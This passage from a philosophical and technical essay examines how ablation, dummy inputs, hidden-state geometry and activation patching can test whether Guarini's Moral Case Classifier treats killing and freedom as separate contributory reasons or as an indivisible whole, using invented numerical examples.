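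The modified test works only if no contributor is also an enabler or disabler. Otherwise we would have to remove a feature because it contributes and also keep it because it enables or disables. Suppose that saving a life counts for an act and also cancels the promise, so that an act that saves a life and breaks the promise scores 6 instead of 2. Breaking the promise then lowers the score by 4 if no life is saved, but doesn't change it if one is. This is why Guarini doesn't let contributors enable or disable one another.

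This restriction is a large assumption. If no contributor can switch off or reverse another, the direction we find after removing the other contributors will still hold when we put them back. But to assume this is close to assuming that there is a weak contributory standard. So we can use the modified test to find the direction of a standard if there is one, but not to find out whether there is one. For that, we have to put the other contributors back, singly and in combination, and check the direction each time.

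We also have to know in advance which inputs are enablers. We know this for promises from our ordinary understanding of morality, but for a trained network we would have to find out, and we may not be able to do that from the scores.

### A reason or its enabler?

Suppose a promise counts in favour of an act only if it was freely made. A classifier can represent this with a product:

score = 4 × promise × freely made

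The score is 4 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Removing the promise lowers the score from 4 to 0, and so does removing the fact that it was freely made. The formula stays the same if we swap the two inputs, so we can't find out which is the reason and which is the enabler just by changing these inputs and reading the score. Dancy would say the promise is the reason, and an ultra-holist would say "freely made promise" contributes as a whole, but both descriptions predict the same score for each of the four input combinations.

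The two inputs seem unequal to us partly because of what the words mean. A promise can exist without being freely made, but "freely made" has nothing to describe if there is no promise. The network still accepts a case with "freely made" set to 1 and "promise" set to 0.

The result also depends on how the builder records the facts. Suppose the second input is "coerced" instead of "freely made", and the score is 4 × promise × (1 − coerced). Every real promise gets the same score as before. But a promise now raises the score from 0 to 4 when the other input is 0, and coercion only cancels the promise's effect. Anyone who ran the ablations would call the promise a reason and coercion a disabler, even though the builder changed only which state to write as 1.

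Testing more features would help a little in deciding whether being freely made is an enabler or a reason. If it also determined whether gifts and contracts counted, but never affected the score by itself, it would be simplest to call it a shared enabler. Someone could still call it a reason that needs an occasion, because the scores would be the same either way.

Tsu (2018), in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, rejects the question's assumption that we can distinguish the features that are reasons from those that only enable them. Tsu calls this assumption "reason individuation" and argues that Dancy's holism presupposes it. A product term fits Tsu's position but isn't evidence for it, because a network could produce the same scores by first computing the promise's strength and then passing it on only if the promise was freely made. Detecting that step would take evidence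 from inside the network.

### What to put in the gap

Removing a feature is easy if the input is a row of 0s and 1s and 0 means "absent", but many networks have no such value. Guarini's network processes a case one phrase at a time, and each phrase is a vector (a list of numbers). To test a case with the verb missing, he put in a vector that had not appeared in the network's training.

A small invented network shows what can go wrong. It represents killing as (1, 1) and letting die as (1, −1), and multiplies the two numbers by weights of −1 and −2. Killing therefore contributes −3 and letting die contributes +1. Freedom from a forced burden adds 0.5. We want to know how the network scores freedom with no act specified, and the answer depends on what we put in place of the verb:

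| In place of the verb | Vector | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| killing | (1, 1) | −2.5 | impermissible |
| letting die | (1, −1) | 1.5 | permissible |
| zeros | (0, 0) | 0.5 | permissible |
| average of the two acts | (1, 0) | −0.5 | impermissible |
| an unseen vector | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | impermissible |
| another unseen vector | (−1, −1) | 3.5 | permissible |

The network gives opposite verdicts for the two unseen vectors. It multiplies an unseen vector by the same weights as any other input, so putting one in a feature's place is not the same as removing the feature. The vector (−1, −1) is the exact opposite of killing, so it contributes +3, more than anything the network learned from real cases. Guarini acknowledges that a network can't deal with a feature, such as autonomy, that was missing from its training cases, and his dummy vector was missing from them too. One unseen vector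 is therefore weak evidence. If we tried fifty and the network gave the same verdict for nearly all of them, that verdict would probably not depend on our choice of dummy.

A feature set to 0 adds nothing to the sum, so 0 is a natural choice of dummy value if it meant "absent" in training. In Keeling's additive model, however, present factors have the value 1 and absent factors have the value −1, so 0 is halfway between them. If a promise has a weight of 10, changing its value from 1 to −1 lowers the total by 20, while changing it to 0 lowers it by only 10.

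An average stays within the range of the training data, but no real act is halfway between killing and letting die. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If three quarters of them were killings, it would be (1, 0.5) and the score would be −1.5.

We could instead draw the missing phrase at random from other cases and average the scores. If killing and letting die are equally common, this gives −0.5, the same as the average vector. The two methods give different results if the network applies tanh to its scores. The average vector then gives −0.46, but the average of the two tanh scores is −0.04. Random draws reasonably compare killing with the acts that might have taken its place, but this differs from comparing killing with nothing. They can also produce cases that make no sense, such as a killing in which nobody dies. We could avoid those by drawing only phrases that fit the rest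 of the case, but the replacement would then depend on the features we kept, which is how SHAP can give credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't use.

Deleting a word from a text can leave something ungrammatical, such as "Jill Jack and is free of the burden", and it moves every later word forward one place. Replacing the word with a mask, or blank symbol, keeps the other words where they were. Some language models, including BERT, were trained with such a symbol, but for others it is another unfamiliar input. Methods such as SPEX mask many words at a time, so their scores may partly reflect how a model responds to text with many words missing.

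Rewording keeps the text natural, but it usually changes more than one thing. "Jill meets Jack" removes both the killing and the death. "Jill lets Jack die" keeps the death but implies that he was already in danger. Critics found much the same problem in Smith and Jones, and Fitzgerald's contrast sets, the altered stories on which moral classifiers did worse, could have it too. Having several people write the alternatives helps, because the result then doesn't depend on one person's wording.

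### Cases unlike any in training

Suppose that every training case involves either killing or letting die, and never both. Two networks could then learn these formulas:

- Network A: −3 × killing
- Network B: 3 × letting die − 3

Formulas A and B both give −3 to killing and 0 to letting die, so they agree on every case they were built for. If we blank out the act by setting both inputs to 0, A gives 0 and B gives −3. Compared with the blank, killing lowers the score in A and makes no difference in B. The test correctly detects a difference between the formulas, but a network could not have learned that difference from the moral labels. Which formula it learns would depend on details of training, such as its starting weights.

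For networks like these, the safer claim is that killing scores three points lower than letting die. Rachels made the same comparison, and it doesn't require replacing either feature with a dummy.

A builder could add cases with blanks to the training set, so that a blank is no longer unfamiliar, but someone would have to decide how to label them. If a case keeps its original label after the builder blanks out the killing, the network may learn to treat a blank as "probably a killing" whenever the rest of the case suggests one. The blank then has a meaning of its own, and we would be explaining a different network from the one we started with.

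### A protocol

A better test of two features, such as killing and freedom, goes like this:

1. Get the scores for all four cells: both features, each one alone, and neither.
2. Repeat this in many contexts. With five features there are ten pairs and eight contexts for each pair, but only 32 different cases to run. With 20 features each pair has 262,144 contexts, so we have to take a sample.
3. Fill the gaps in several ways. Five kinds of dummy turn the 32 cases into 156 runs, because the complete case has no gap to fill.
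4. Record the score before any squashing, as well as the verdict.
5. Fit an explanation to some of the combinations and use it to predict the others.
6. If possible, repeat everything on copies of the network trained from different starting weights.

Here are some invented scores for killing and freedom in one context:

| Dummy | Neither | Killing | Freedom | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
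| zeros | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| average | −0.5 | −2.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| unseen vector | 3 | −3.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 3 |

The third row shows that the features can interact, though perhaps only for inputs that no real case contains. With only the zeros or the average, we would have concluded that the network adds a separate amount for each feature, but then the interaction would be zero whatever dummy we used. The direction of each feature's effect depends less on the dummy. Adding killing lowers the score in all three rows, with or without freedom, and adding freedom to a killing always raises it. But adding freedom without killing lowers the score from 3 to 2.5 when the dummy is the unseen vector. So these scores support a weak standard against killing more strongly than a weak standard in favour of freedom.

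If the effects of features add up, their interactions should be close to zero in every context and with every dummy, and the sum of their separate effects should predict the scores we held back. Interactions in a trained network will hardly ever be exactly zero, so we can judge whether one is small by comparing it with the effects of single features and with how much the results vary between copies of the network.

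A weak standard against killing requires killing to lower the score in every context, though the amount may vary. One reliable exception refutes it, so testing contexts chosen to look for exceptions is more useful than testing many similar ones. If killing seems to have no effect in some context, we should check the score before tanh is applied, because tanh could have hidden a small effect.

Reversal is the easiest result to establish. If killing lowers the score in one context and raises it in another, and this happens with every dummy and in cases like those in training, then the direction of its effect depends on context. Sometimes the verdicts alone are enough to show this. If adding killing makes a permissible act impermissible in one context and an impermissible act permissible in another, no change of scale can explain the reversal.

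No pattern in the four cells proves that two features contribute as an indivisible whole. The best evidence would be that neither feature has any effect without the other in any context, and that their effects in other combinations don't help us predict the pair's score. Suppose killing and freedom each interact with self-defence, revenge and saving lives. If a rule fitted to those combinations also predicts the score for "killing to escape a burden", we don't need a separate entry for the pair to predict its score. If every such rule fails for this pair but works for the others, an indivisible contribution is a serious possibility, though a rule with a special exception for killings that bring freedom would predict the same scores.

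## What did the dummy test find in a network trained on moral cases?

In reply to a challenge from the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, Dancy suggested that neural networks might learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, finds two hypotheses in this reply. The first is that a network can generalise from the moral cases it has learned to new ones. The second is that it can do so without general standards of any kind, including contributory ones. We can check the first by keeping some cases out of training and testing the network on them. The second is much harder to check, because a network could be using a standard that nobody built into it.

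Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion in a series of papers that began in 2005. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he used small networks to raise doubts about the second hypothesis. His argument relies on surveyable standards, and he suspects that a principle filling even one volume of an encyclopaedia would be too long for people to reason with. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), he explains that he builds such models to understand how humans reason about ethics, not to make robots behave better. By then he was defending a middle position, in which neither principles nor cases come first. The dummy test appears in his 2013 *Topoi* paper on Jill's case.

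### The Moral Case Classifier

The network in that paper, the Moral Case Classifier, has only 57 artificial neurons: 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. It is a simple recurrent network, a design that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described in 1990 for handling sequences such as sentences. Every case has the same form, with optional parts in brackets:

agent, action, agent, (motives), (consequences)

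The agents are Jack and Jill, and one of them either kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives and eight possible consequences, which brings the total to 18 phrases, each with its own code of eight numbers. "Jill kills Jack to make money" and "Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge" both have a target of −1, for impermissible. If Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved, the target is 1, for permissible.

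The network takes in a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the values of its hidden units to the context units, which feed them back in with the next phrase. The context units therefore act as a memory of the case so far. Leaving out any biases, we can write

hₜ = g(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁) and yₜ = g(v hₜ)

Here xₜ is the code for phrase t, hₜ is the list of hidden values after that phrase, and yₜ is the output. W, U and v are the weights, and g is a squashing function.

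A phrase adds the same 24 numbers, W xₜ, to the hidden units' input wherever it occurs. The effect of those numbers on the output still depends on the earlier phrases, because g flattens large totals. Features can therefore interact immediately after the addition.

If every context unit feeds every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, the network has 192 + 576 + 24 = 792 weights. They would fit on a few printed pages, but nobody could use them as a premise in an argument. A network can therefore contain a short, exact rule for getting from a case to a verdict without containing a surveyable standard.

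Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Even if we ignore the order of motives and consequences, the phrases allow 65,536 cases, though many would make little sense. His 326 cases are about one in 200 of these. Every training case had at least one motive or consequence, but some test cases had neither.

### The results and three explanations

Four of his results concern killing and freedom from an imposed burden:

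- "Jack kills Jill" and "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, come out impermissible.
- "Jill [dummy] Jack and freedom from imposed burden results" comes out permissible. The dummy is a code that never occurred in training.
- Killing with freedom comes out impermissible in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases.
- Allowing to die with freedom comes out permissible in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases.

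The test cases give some support to Dancy's first hypothesis, since the network classified 66 new freedom cases as its builder intended after training on only eight.

Guarini considers three explanations of how the network treats killing with freedom. The first is that killing counts in favour of the act and freedom against it, the second is the reverse, and the third is that the two contribute jointly, with no separate shares. He rejects the first because the network classifies killing alone as impermissible, and he takes the dummy result to support the second. He claims only a weak standard for each feature, and says he has not done enough analysis to know whether some features also amplify or attenuate others.

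His list of explanations contains a slip. He says killing with freedom comes out permissible because freedom outweighs the killing, but by his own counts all 37 such cases come out impermissible. Later in the same discussion he says killing outweighs freedom at the output, which fits the counts, and his companion chapter also treats these cases as impermissible.

The slip makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The verdict on a killing is the same with or without freedom. If adding freedom had changed it from impermissible to permissible, we would have direct evidence that freedom counts in favour of an act. Instead, the evidence has to come from the dummy sentence or from the cases of allowing to die.

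The cases of allowing to die don't provide evidence that the network uses freedom. A rule that used only the verb, making every killing impermissible and every allowing to die permissible, would classify all 74 freedom cases correctly. The network can't apply this rule everywhere, because allowing someone to die out of revenge is impermissible. But it could treat allowing to die as permissible unless something such as revenge counts against it, and then it wouldn't need to use freedom.

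Guarini presents the equal counts for a different purpose. He points out that exactly half of the freedom cases were permissible, so freedom's favourable effect inside the network can't be explained by most of those cases being permissible. This is a fair point, but freedom could still be a favourable sign if fewer than half of the other cases were permissible.

### The missing fourth run

The network classifies the dummy sentence as permissible when it includes freedom. To conclude that freedom counts in the act's favour, we need to know how the network classifies the same sentence without freedom, and neither of the 2013 papers reports this. If the network also classifies "Jill [dummy] Jack" as permissible, it may simply give that verdict whenever nothing counts against the act.

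Here are scores for four invented networks, all of which match the reported verdicts. A score of zero or above is permissible.

| Case | Reported verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| killing | impermissible | −3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| killing, freedom | impermissible | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| dummy, freedom | permissible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| allowing to die, freedom | permissible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
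| dummy alone | none | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| allowing to die alone | none | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In network A, freedom always raises the score by 2, as the second explanation requires. In B it has no effect. In C it lowers every score by 1, so C has a contributory standard against acts that bring freedom, the opposite of what the dummy test was supposed to show. In D it lowers the score by 2 if the act is a killing and raises it by 2 otherwise.

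Networks B and C also show that the list of three explanations is incomplete. Killing could count against an act while freedom counts neither for nor against it, or both could count against it.

If the network classified the dummy alone as impermissible, that would rule out B and C, because adding freedom would have changed the verdict. If it classified the dummy alone as permissible, we would have to compare the two scores to find the direction of freedom's effect. The network probably did compute the missing score, since it produces an output after every phrase and would have produced one for "Jill [dummy] Jack" before receiving the phrase about freedom.

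We could also avoid the dummy by comparing "Jill allows Jack to die" with the same case plus freedom. Both cases use only phrases from training. If the network classifies only the first as impermissible, freedom has changed the verdict, and that result doesn't depend on how the network processes the dummy.

We would need the scores for killing with and without freedom to distinguish A from D, since the verdict is "impermissible" in both cases. Ideally, we would read them before the network squashes them, because training pushes both outputs towards −1.

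### Which verb does the dummy resemble?

Only two verbs occurred in training, "kills" and "allows to die", and in the freedom cases the verb completely determined the verdict. The network therefore had to respond differently to the codes for the two verbs. A dummy goes through the same weights. If the network responds to it more as it responds to "allows to die", it will classify the sentence as permissible, because it was trained to give that verdict for "allows to die" in the freedom cases.

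So the result may show only that this dummy resembled one verb more than the other. If freedom made no difference and the dummy were equally likely to resemble either verb, we would still get "permissible" about half the time. If Guarini had chosen a dummy closer to "kills", the same network might have returned "impermissible", and freedom would have seemed to count against the act.

The input units make it hard to find a neutral dummy. Each of the 18 phrases is coded as only eight numbers, so the codes can't all be independent. Unless the codes leave a direction in that eight-number space unused, every possible dummy is a weighted mixture of codes for real phrases, perhaps part "kills", part "Jack" and part "out of revenge". If they do leave one unused, ordinary training does not adjust the weights along it, so the response to a dummy in that direction depends on the network's random starting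 weights.

A row of eight zeros is a partial exception, since it adds nothing to what the hidden units receive. But the network would still process its memory one extra time, so using zeros isn't quite the same as leaving out the verb.

Trying many dummies would deal with the problem of resemblance. But a network that defaults to "permissible" would give that verdict with nearly every dummy, so we would also need to test each dummy without freedom.

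Another control would be "Jill [dummy] Jack out of revenge". If the network classified this case as impermissible, we would know that it doesn't classify every case with a dummy verb as permissible. We still wouldn't know that freedom counts in favour of an act, since the network might classify a dummy act as permissible unless revenge or some other unfavourable feature is present.

### What the training targets had already taught

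Guarini compares two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target output is zero until the whole case has been presented, then 1 or −1. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case as it comes in. Subcase training was always faster, and it sometimes worked on networks that straight training couldn't train at all. This is probably because straight training corrects how the network handles a verb only through an error that appears several phrases later. Guarini used subcase training for all the results described here.

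He writes that he never directly trained the network on cases like "Jack kills Jill". But every longer case in which Jack kills Jill begins with those three phrases, and if the network has to classify a case as it comes in, those phrases need their own target. How we should interpret the test of killing alone depends on that target.

If the target was the right label for "Jack kills Jill" as a complete case, presumably −1, the test checked only whether the network had retained what it had been taught. "Never directly trained" would then mean that no training case ended at that point.

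The target might instead have been the label of the full case, which would have been −1 for a killing "to make money" and 1 for a killing "in self-defence". A network that minimises its squared error on conflicting targets tends towards their average. If 20 killings were impermissible and 10 permissible, for example, the average would be −0.33, and the network would classify killing alone as impermissible. This would reflect the mix of killings in the training set, much as Rachels thought that our view of killing reflects the murders we read about in newspapers.

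Killing still counts against an act in this network under either possibility, because where a standard came from doesn't affect whether the network has it. But the difference matters a great deal for Dancy's suggestion, because he wanted to know whether a system could learn right and wrong without being given principles. A trainer who supplies a target of −1 every time someone kills someone, whatever happens next, comes very close to supplying the principle that killing counts against an act.

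Subcase training may also have affected how the features combine. Targets partway through a case encourage the network to keep a running verdict, which each new phrase can raise or lower. Contributory standards describe this pattern, so it is less surprising after subcase training than after straight training. Subcase training doesn't guarantee it, though, because a table with a separate entry for every partial case could meet the same targets. Repeating the tests on a network trained only by straight training would show how much the result depends on the training method.

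### Why the order of the phrases matters

In a recurrent network, the effect of a phrase can depend on its position in the input. Suppose a network has one hidden unit that applies tanh to the current input plus half the unit's previous value, and the unit's value is the score. The input is −2 for killing and 1.5 for freedom. If killing comes first, the score is −0.96 after killing and 0.77 after freedom. If freedom comes first, the score is 0.91 after freedom and −0.91 after killing. The same two features therefore produce different verdicts depending on which comes last.

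Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compare two networks that classify moral situations, only one of which is subject to order effects. Order effects are also common in people, and psychologists have found them even in professional philosophers judging moral cases. Guarini and Benko accept that some of these effects are local failures of intelligence, but they hypothesize that the mechanisms behind them may also do a lot of good. Their comparison supports this, since the network with order effects had advantages in learning and in tolerating noise.

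The fixed order of phrases complicates the dummy test. In the Moral Case Classifier, the verb is always the second phrase and consequences always come at the end. Killing therefore always appears early and freedom late, so we can't tell how much of freedom's effect is due to its position. If the network gives extra weight to whatever comes last, freedom will seem more important than it would in another order.

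The dummy also affects later steps. It changes the hidden values at the second phrase, and the network feeds those values back in when it processes "Jack". It then feeds the resulting values back in with "freedom from imposed burden results". By then, the network's memory may be unlike any that occurred in training. The test therefore measures the effect of freedom on the memory the dummy left behind, and that effect may differ from the one freedom has when there is no verb.

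Leaving out the second step would not solve this, because "Jack" would then come straight after "Jill", where the network had always received a verb. Putting freedom first would separate its position from its meaning, but a consequence at the start of a case would be as unfamiliar to the network as a dummy. A better approach would be to train a new network on cases with their phrases in varied orders and then run the dummy test in each order.

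Noise tolerance, usually an advantage, could make a dummy less neutral. A network that tolerates noise responds to a slightly damaged code for "allows to die" almost as if it were undamaged, so it may also respond to a nearby dummy as if it meant "allows to die". The verdict would then stay "permissible" across small changes to the dummy, and this stability could easily be mistaken for evidence about freedom. The test therefore needs widely spread dummies, including some near "kills".

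Interaction terms and Shapley values assume that a score depends only on which features are present. In a recurrent network, the score can also depend on their order, so we have to fix the order before we compare cases. A network without order effects, like the second one that Guarini and Benko tested, would be a useful control. If freedom still raised the score with a wide range of dummies in such a network, freedom's late position could not explain the increase.

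### Separate when apart, joined when together

If someone did all these runs and found that killing alone lowers the score and freedom alone raises it, an ultra holist could accept both findings. As Guarini describes her position, killing and freedom may each contribute when they occur apart, while only the combination contributes when they occur together. Each of his tests of a single feature leaves the other one out, so neither can refute her. He grants that her view is logically possible, but calls it "a little odd" given the results.

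This argument has some force, because the phrase about freedom has the same code and goes through the same weights after "kills" as after "allows to die". The holist needs to explain how the phrase's separate contribution disappears in one case and not in the other. But the network could do this if a hidden unit responded strongly only when the memory of a killing and the phrase about freedom arrived together, and other units cancelled the effects that each has alone.

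The 33 new killing-with-freedom cases don't rule out this kind of holism either. Guarini argues generally that indivisible wholes would make it impossible to classify new cases. This argument works best if the whole is a complete case, because a new case would then match nothing already learned. Here the supposed whole is only a pair of features, and the pair appears in all 37 cases. A network could learn from the four training examples that killing with freedom counts heavily against an act, and then apply this to the other 33, which combine the pair with different motives and consequences.

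The verdicts don't support the holist over Guarini, because the hypothesis that killing outweighs freedom explains them equally well. Guarini therefore bases his main reply on the hidden units, where he finds that killing and freedom have opposite effects on the positions of cases.

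## Can the network's internal states show whether a combination acts as one whole?

### A map of 326 cases

After Guarini's network processes a whole case, each of its 24 hidden units holds a number. Guarini treats these numbers as the coordinates of a point, so his 326 cases become 326 points in a 24-dimensional space. The arrangement of the points is a by-product of learning to classify the cases, since nobody specified which cases resemble each other. Guarini uses this arrangement to argue that killing and freedom contribute separately even when they occur together.

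Guarini used principal component analysis to see the arrangement. This method rotates a cloud of points to bring out its shape. The first principal component is the line along which the points spread out most, such as the length of a cigar-shaped cloud. The second is the line of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. He drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed its values on the first 14 components.

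Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the first component. In general, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. He drew the fifth component as the height of each case's cone. Among the permissible cases, the cones were tall when the case involved freedom or the saving of many innocent lives, and even taller when it involved both.

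Guarini then measured how far a case lies from each group, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In this formula, x is the case, μ is the group's average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the group spreads in each direction. The formula measures distance relative to that spread. If members of a group typically differ by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a gap of 10 in the first direction counts the same as a gap of 1 in the second.

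By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini attributes this to a difference between two sets of weights. The weights leading into the hidden units make killing count against an act and freedom count for it, with freedom counting more. The weights leading to the output preserve those directions but make killing count more than freedom.

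He thinks that indivisible wholes wouldn't explain why killing reliably puts a case further towards the impermissible end than similar cases without killing, or why adding freedom moves it back. They also wouldn't explain why killing for freedom doesn't lie closest to other impermissible cases, such as killing for money. An ultra holist can't answer that freedom pulls the case away from them, because that would give freedom a contribution of its own.

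Guarini answers the objection that he chose the metric arbitrarily by saying that researchers widely use principal components to examine networks, and that the Mahalanobis distance doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve. He isn't committed to this metric, and he grants that another might change which cases count as similar. But he argues that the holist would still have to explain how cases can be more or less similar if their parts contribute nothing.

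That is a reasonable defence of contributory standards in general, but it gives less support to the two-stage explanation. The first stage is the claim that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units. The evidence for this is a measure of distance, and a different metric might reverse the result.

### What the output unit reads

The output unit multiplies each of the 24 hidden values by a weight and adds up the results, so only movement along one direction in the space can change the score. The Mahalanobis distance counts every direction and magnifies gaps in directions where the group hardly varies, even though those directions may have no effect on the score.

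In this invented example, each case has two hidden values, and the output unit reads only the first. A case is permissible if that value is zero or above.

| | Value the output reads | Value the output ignores |
|---|---|---|
| permissible cases | average 2, spread 1 | average 1, spread 0.2 |
| impermissible cases | average −2, spread 1 | average 0, spread 0.2 |
| killing for freedom | −1 | 1 |

The straight-line distance from killing for freedom to the permissible average is 3, and to the impermissible average about 1.4. The Mahalanobis distance is still 3 for the permissible cases, but √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1, for the impermissible ones. By this measure, killing for freedom is closer to the permissible cases because of a number that plays no part in the verdict.

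This example also shows that we don't need two stages. Suppose killing lowers the first value by 2, and freedom raises both values by 1. These amounts don't change on the way to the output. Freedom seems stronger in the hidden units only because the distance gives so much weight to the second value.

The case might lie near the permissible ones for less interesting reasons. The phrase about freedom comes at the end of a case, so it has just affected the hidden units when Guarini reads them, whether or not the output uses the information. Freedom is mentioned in 37 permissible and 37 impermissible cases, but the two groups may differ in size. If 100 of the 326 cases were permissible, freedom would occur in 37 per cent of the permissible cases and only 16 per cent of the others, which would pull the permissible average towards any case that mentions it. Also, if the permissible cases were three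 times as spread out as the impermissible ones, a point midway between the two averages would count as three times closer to the permissible group. It would help to know how many cases of killing for money or revenge also lie nearer to the permissible cases.

The first principal component is better evidence, because it lines up with the verdict and so probably lies close to the direction that determines the output. Anyone with the network's weights could check this by measuring the angle between the two directions. If they line up, and adding freedom moves a killing back along this component, then freedom counts in favour of the act even though the verdict stays the same. The dummy test couldn't establish this. Guarini describes the movement but gives no figures for matched cases.

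In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a large gap between what we can read from a language model's network and what the network uses. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. They then searched the models' weights for directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, which anyone inspecting the weights would expect to help decide the answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the answer. Some of the other directions had no effect, and some pushed against the answer the model gave.

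### Subtracting the killing

A stronger test changes the hidden values and observes what happens to the verdict. For killing and freedom, it would go like this:

1. Choose pairs of cases that differ only in whether Jill kills Jack or allows him to die. Leave out every case that mentions freedom.
2. In each pair, subtract the hidden values for allowing to die from those for killing, and average the differences over all the pairs. Call the resulting 24 numbers the killing direction.
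3. Take a case of killing with freedom, subtract the killing direction from its hidden values, and let the network continue from there.
4. Compare the result with the network's ordinary result for allowing to die with freedom.
5. As a control, repeat step 3 with a random direction of the same length and with the direction for an unrelated feature.

The test assumes that the network represents killing as a linear feature direction, meaning that the same shift in its activations (the values of its internal units) stands for killing in every case. Much research on language models makes a similar assumption. For example, researchers steer what a model writes by adding a concept's direction to the model's activations.

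A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activation at one layer and word position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the shift in this context. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else.

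Copying all the hidden values would prove nothing in Guarini's network, because they are all the network retains of the case so far. Replacing them with the values for "Jill allows Jack to die" simply replaces the case. An interchange intervention copies only the part that is supposed to represent one feature. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write it as

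ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)A h₁ + D A h₂]

Here h₁ holds the activations we want to change and h₂ those we copy from. A converts both into new coordinates, D selects the coordinates that represent the feature, I − D keeps h₁'s other coordinates, and A⁻¹ converts the result back. In distributed alignment search, researchers train A until swapping the selected coordinates changes the model's behaviour in the way they predicted.

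It matters where we subtract the killing direction. If we do it after the last phrase, only the output unit's weighted sum remains, so the subtraction changes the score by the same amount in every case. The test then succeeds exactly when killing has its usual effect on the score in the presence of freedom, which we could have learned from the four combinations' scores. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, that the effect of patching one component can't depend on the rest of the model if everything after the patch amounts to a weighted sum plus a constant.

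To learn more than we can from the scores, we should subtract the killing direction before the network's last squashing step. Guarini's cases can have several consequences, so we could subtract it just after the phrase about freedom and then present another, such as one about saving many innocent lives.

### What success and failure would mean

An earlier example compared a network that adds −3 for killing and +1 for freedom with one that stores a separate entry for the pair. Their scores are identical, but their hidden values needn't be:

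| Case | Adding network | Storing network | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| killing | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −3 |
| freedom | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| both | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −2 |
| both, minus the killing direction | 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The adding network's output weights are −3 and 1, and the storing network's are −3, 1 and −2. Subtracting the killing direction gives the score for freedom alone in both networks. It also gives the hidden values for freedom alone in the adding network, but in the storing network it gives −1, 0, 1, which no real case produces. If a further layer turned negative values into zeros before the score was computed, as units in many networks do, the storing network's score would remain −2, and its verdict would still be "impermissible" even though the subtraction was meant to remove the killing.

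We should therefore compare the hidden values as well as the verdicts. It is even simpler to apply the interaction formula to each hidden unit, which gives 0 and 0 for the adding network and −1, −1 and 1 for the storing network. The difference doesn't show in the output because the output weights combine the storing network's values into 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. In a trained network, squashing would prevent exact zeros even if the features contributed separately, so we would have to judge each result against the unit's ordinary variation.

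The subtraction is strong evidence against ultra holism if it succeeds in many unseen cases, gives the right hidden values as well as the right verdict, and works much better than the control directions. Killing would then have its own share in the combination, and removing that share would leave freedom's. This result wouldn't show that killing always has the same share, because the test covers only the contexts we tried.

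Failure is harder to interpret. If freedom amplifies or attenuates killing, subtracting some multiple of the killing direction, such as 1.5 times, should work in all the cases with freedom. If no multiple works, we could estimate a new direction from half of those cases and test it on the other half. The new direction would work if the network represents killing differently when freedom is present, as an extreme holist might expect. It would also work for the storing network, because the difference between that network's values for "both" and "freedom" is always the same. Success would therefore neither prove nor rule out an indivisible contribution.

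The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other reasons a patch can fail. The copied value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the information may be spread over many directions. It recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches of unrelated states.

Real networks seem to combine signals in several ways at once. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) found three kinds of connection in a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, for example by completing "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". AND gates need all their inputs, OR gates need only one, and ADDER gates sum them. The AND gates almost always combined components with different functions, and the ADDER gates tended to link layers that were far apart. A moral classifier could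 likewise add some features and require others jointly, so a result for killing and freedom might not hold for other pairs.

### The right verdict by the wrong route

Even when an intervention gives the expected verdict, it may do so through a computation that the network never uses on real cases. Suppose we add the killing direction to the storing network's values for freedom. They become 1, 1, 0, and the score is −3 + 1 = −2, which is correct for both features together. But on real cases the network uses the third unit to get −2, and that unit is now off, so we would have shown only how the network could add the features, which it never does.

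Grant and colleagues give an example of a small network that gives positive scores to class A and zero to class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs makes both scores positive, as intended, but one becomes positive by a false route, entirely through a unit that no natural input activates. The researchers also prove that copying individual coordinates from one natural state to another will eventually produce an unnatural state, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinates. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its top point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, which is outside the disc.

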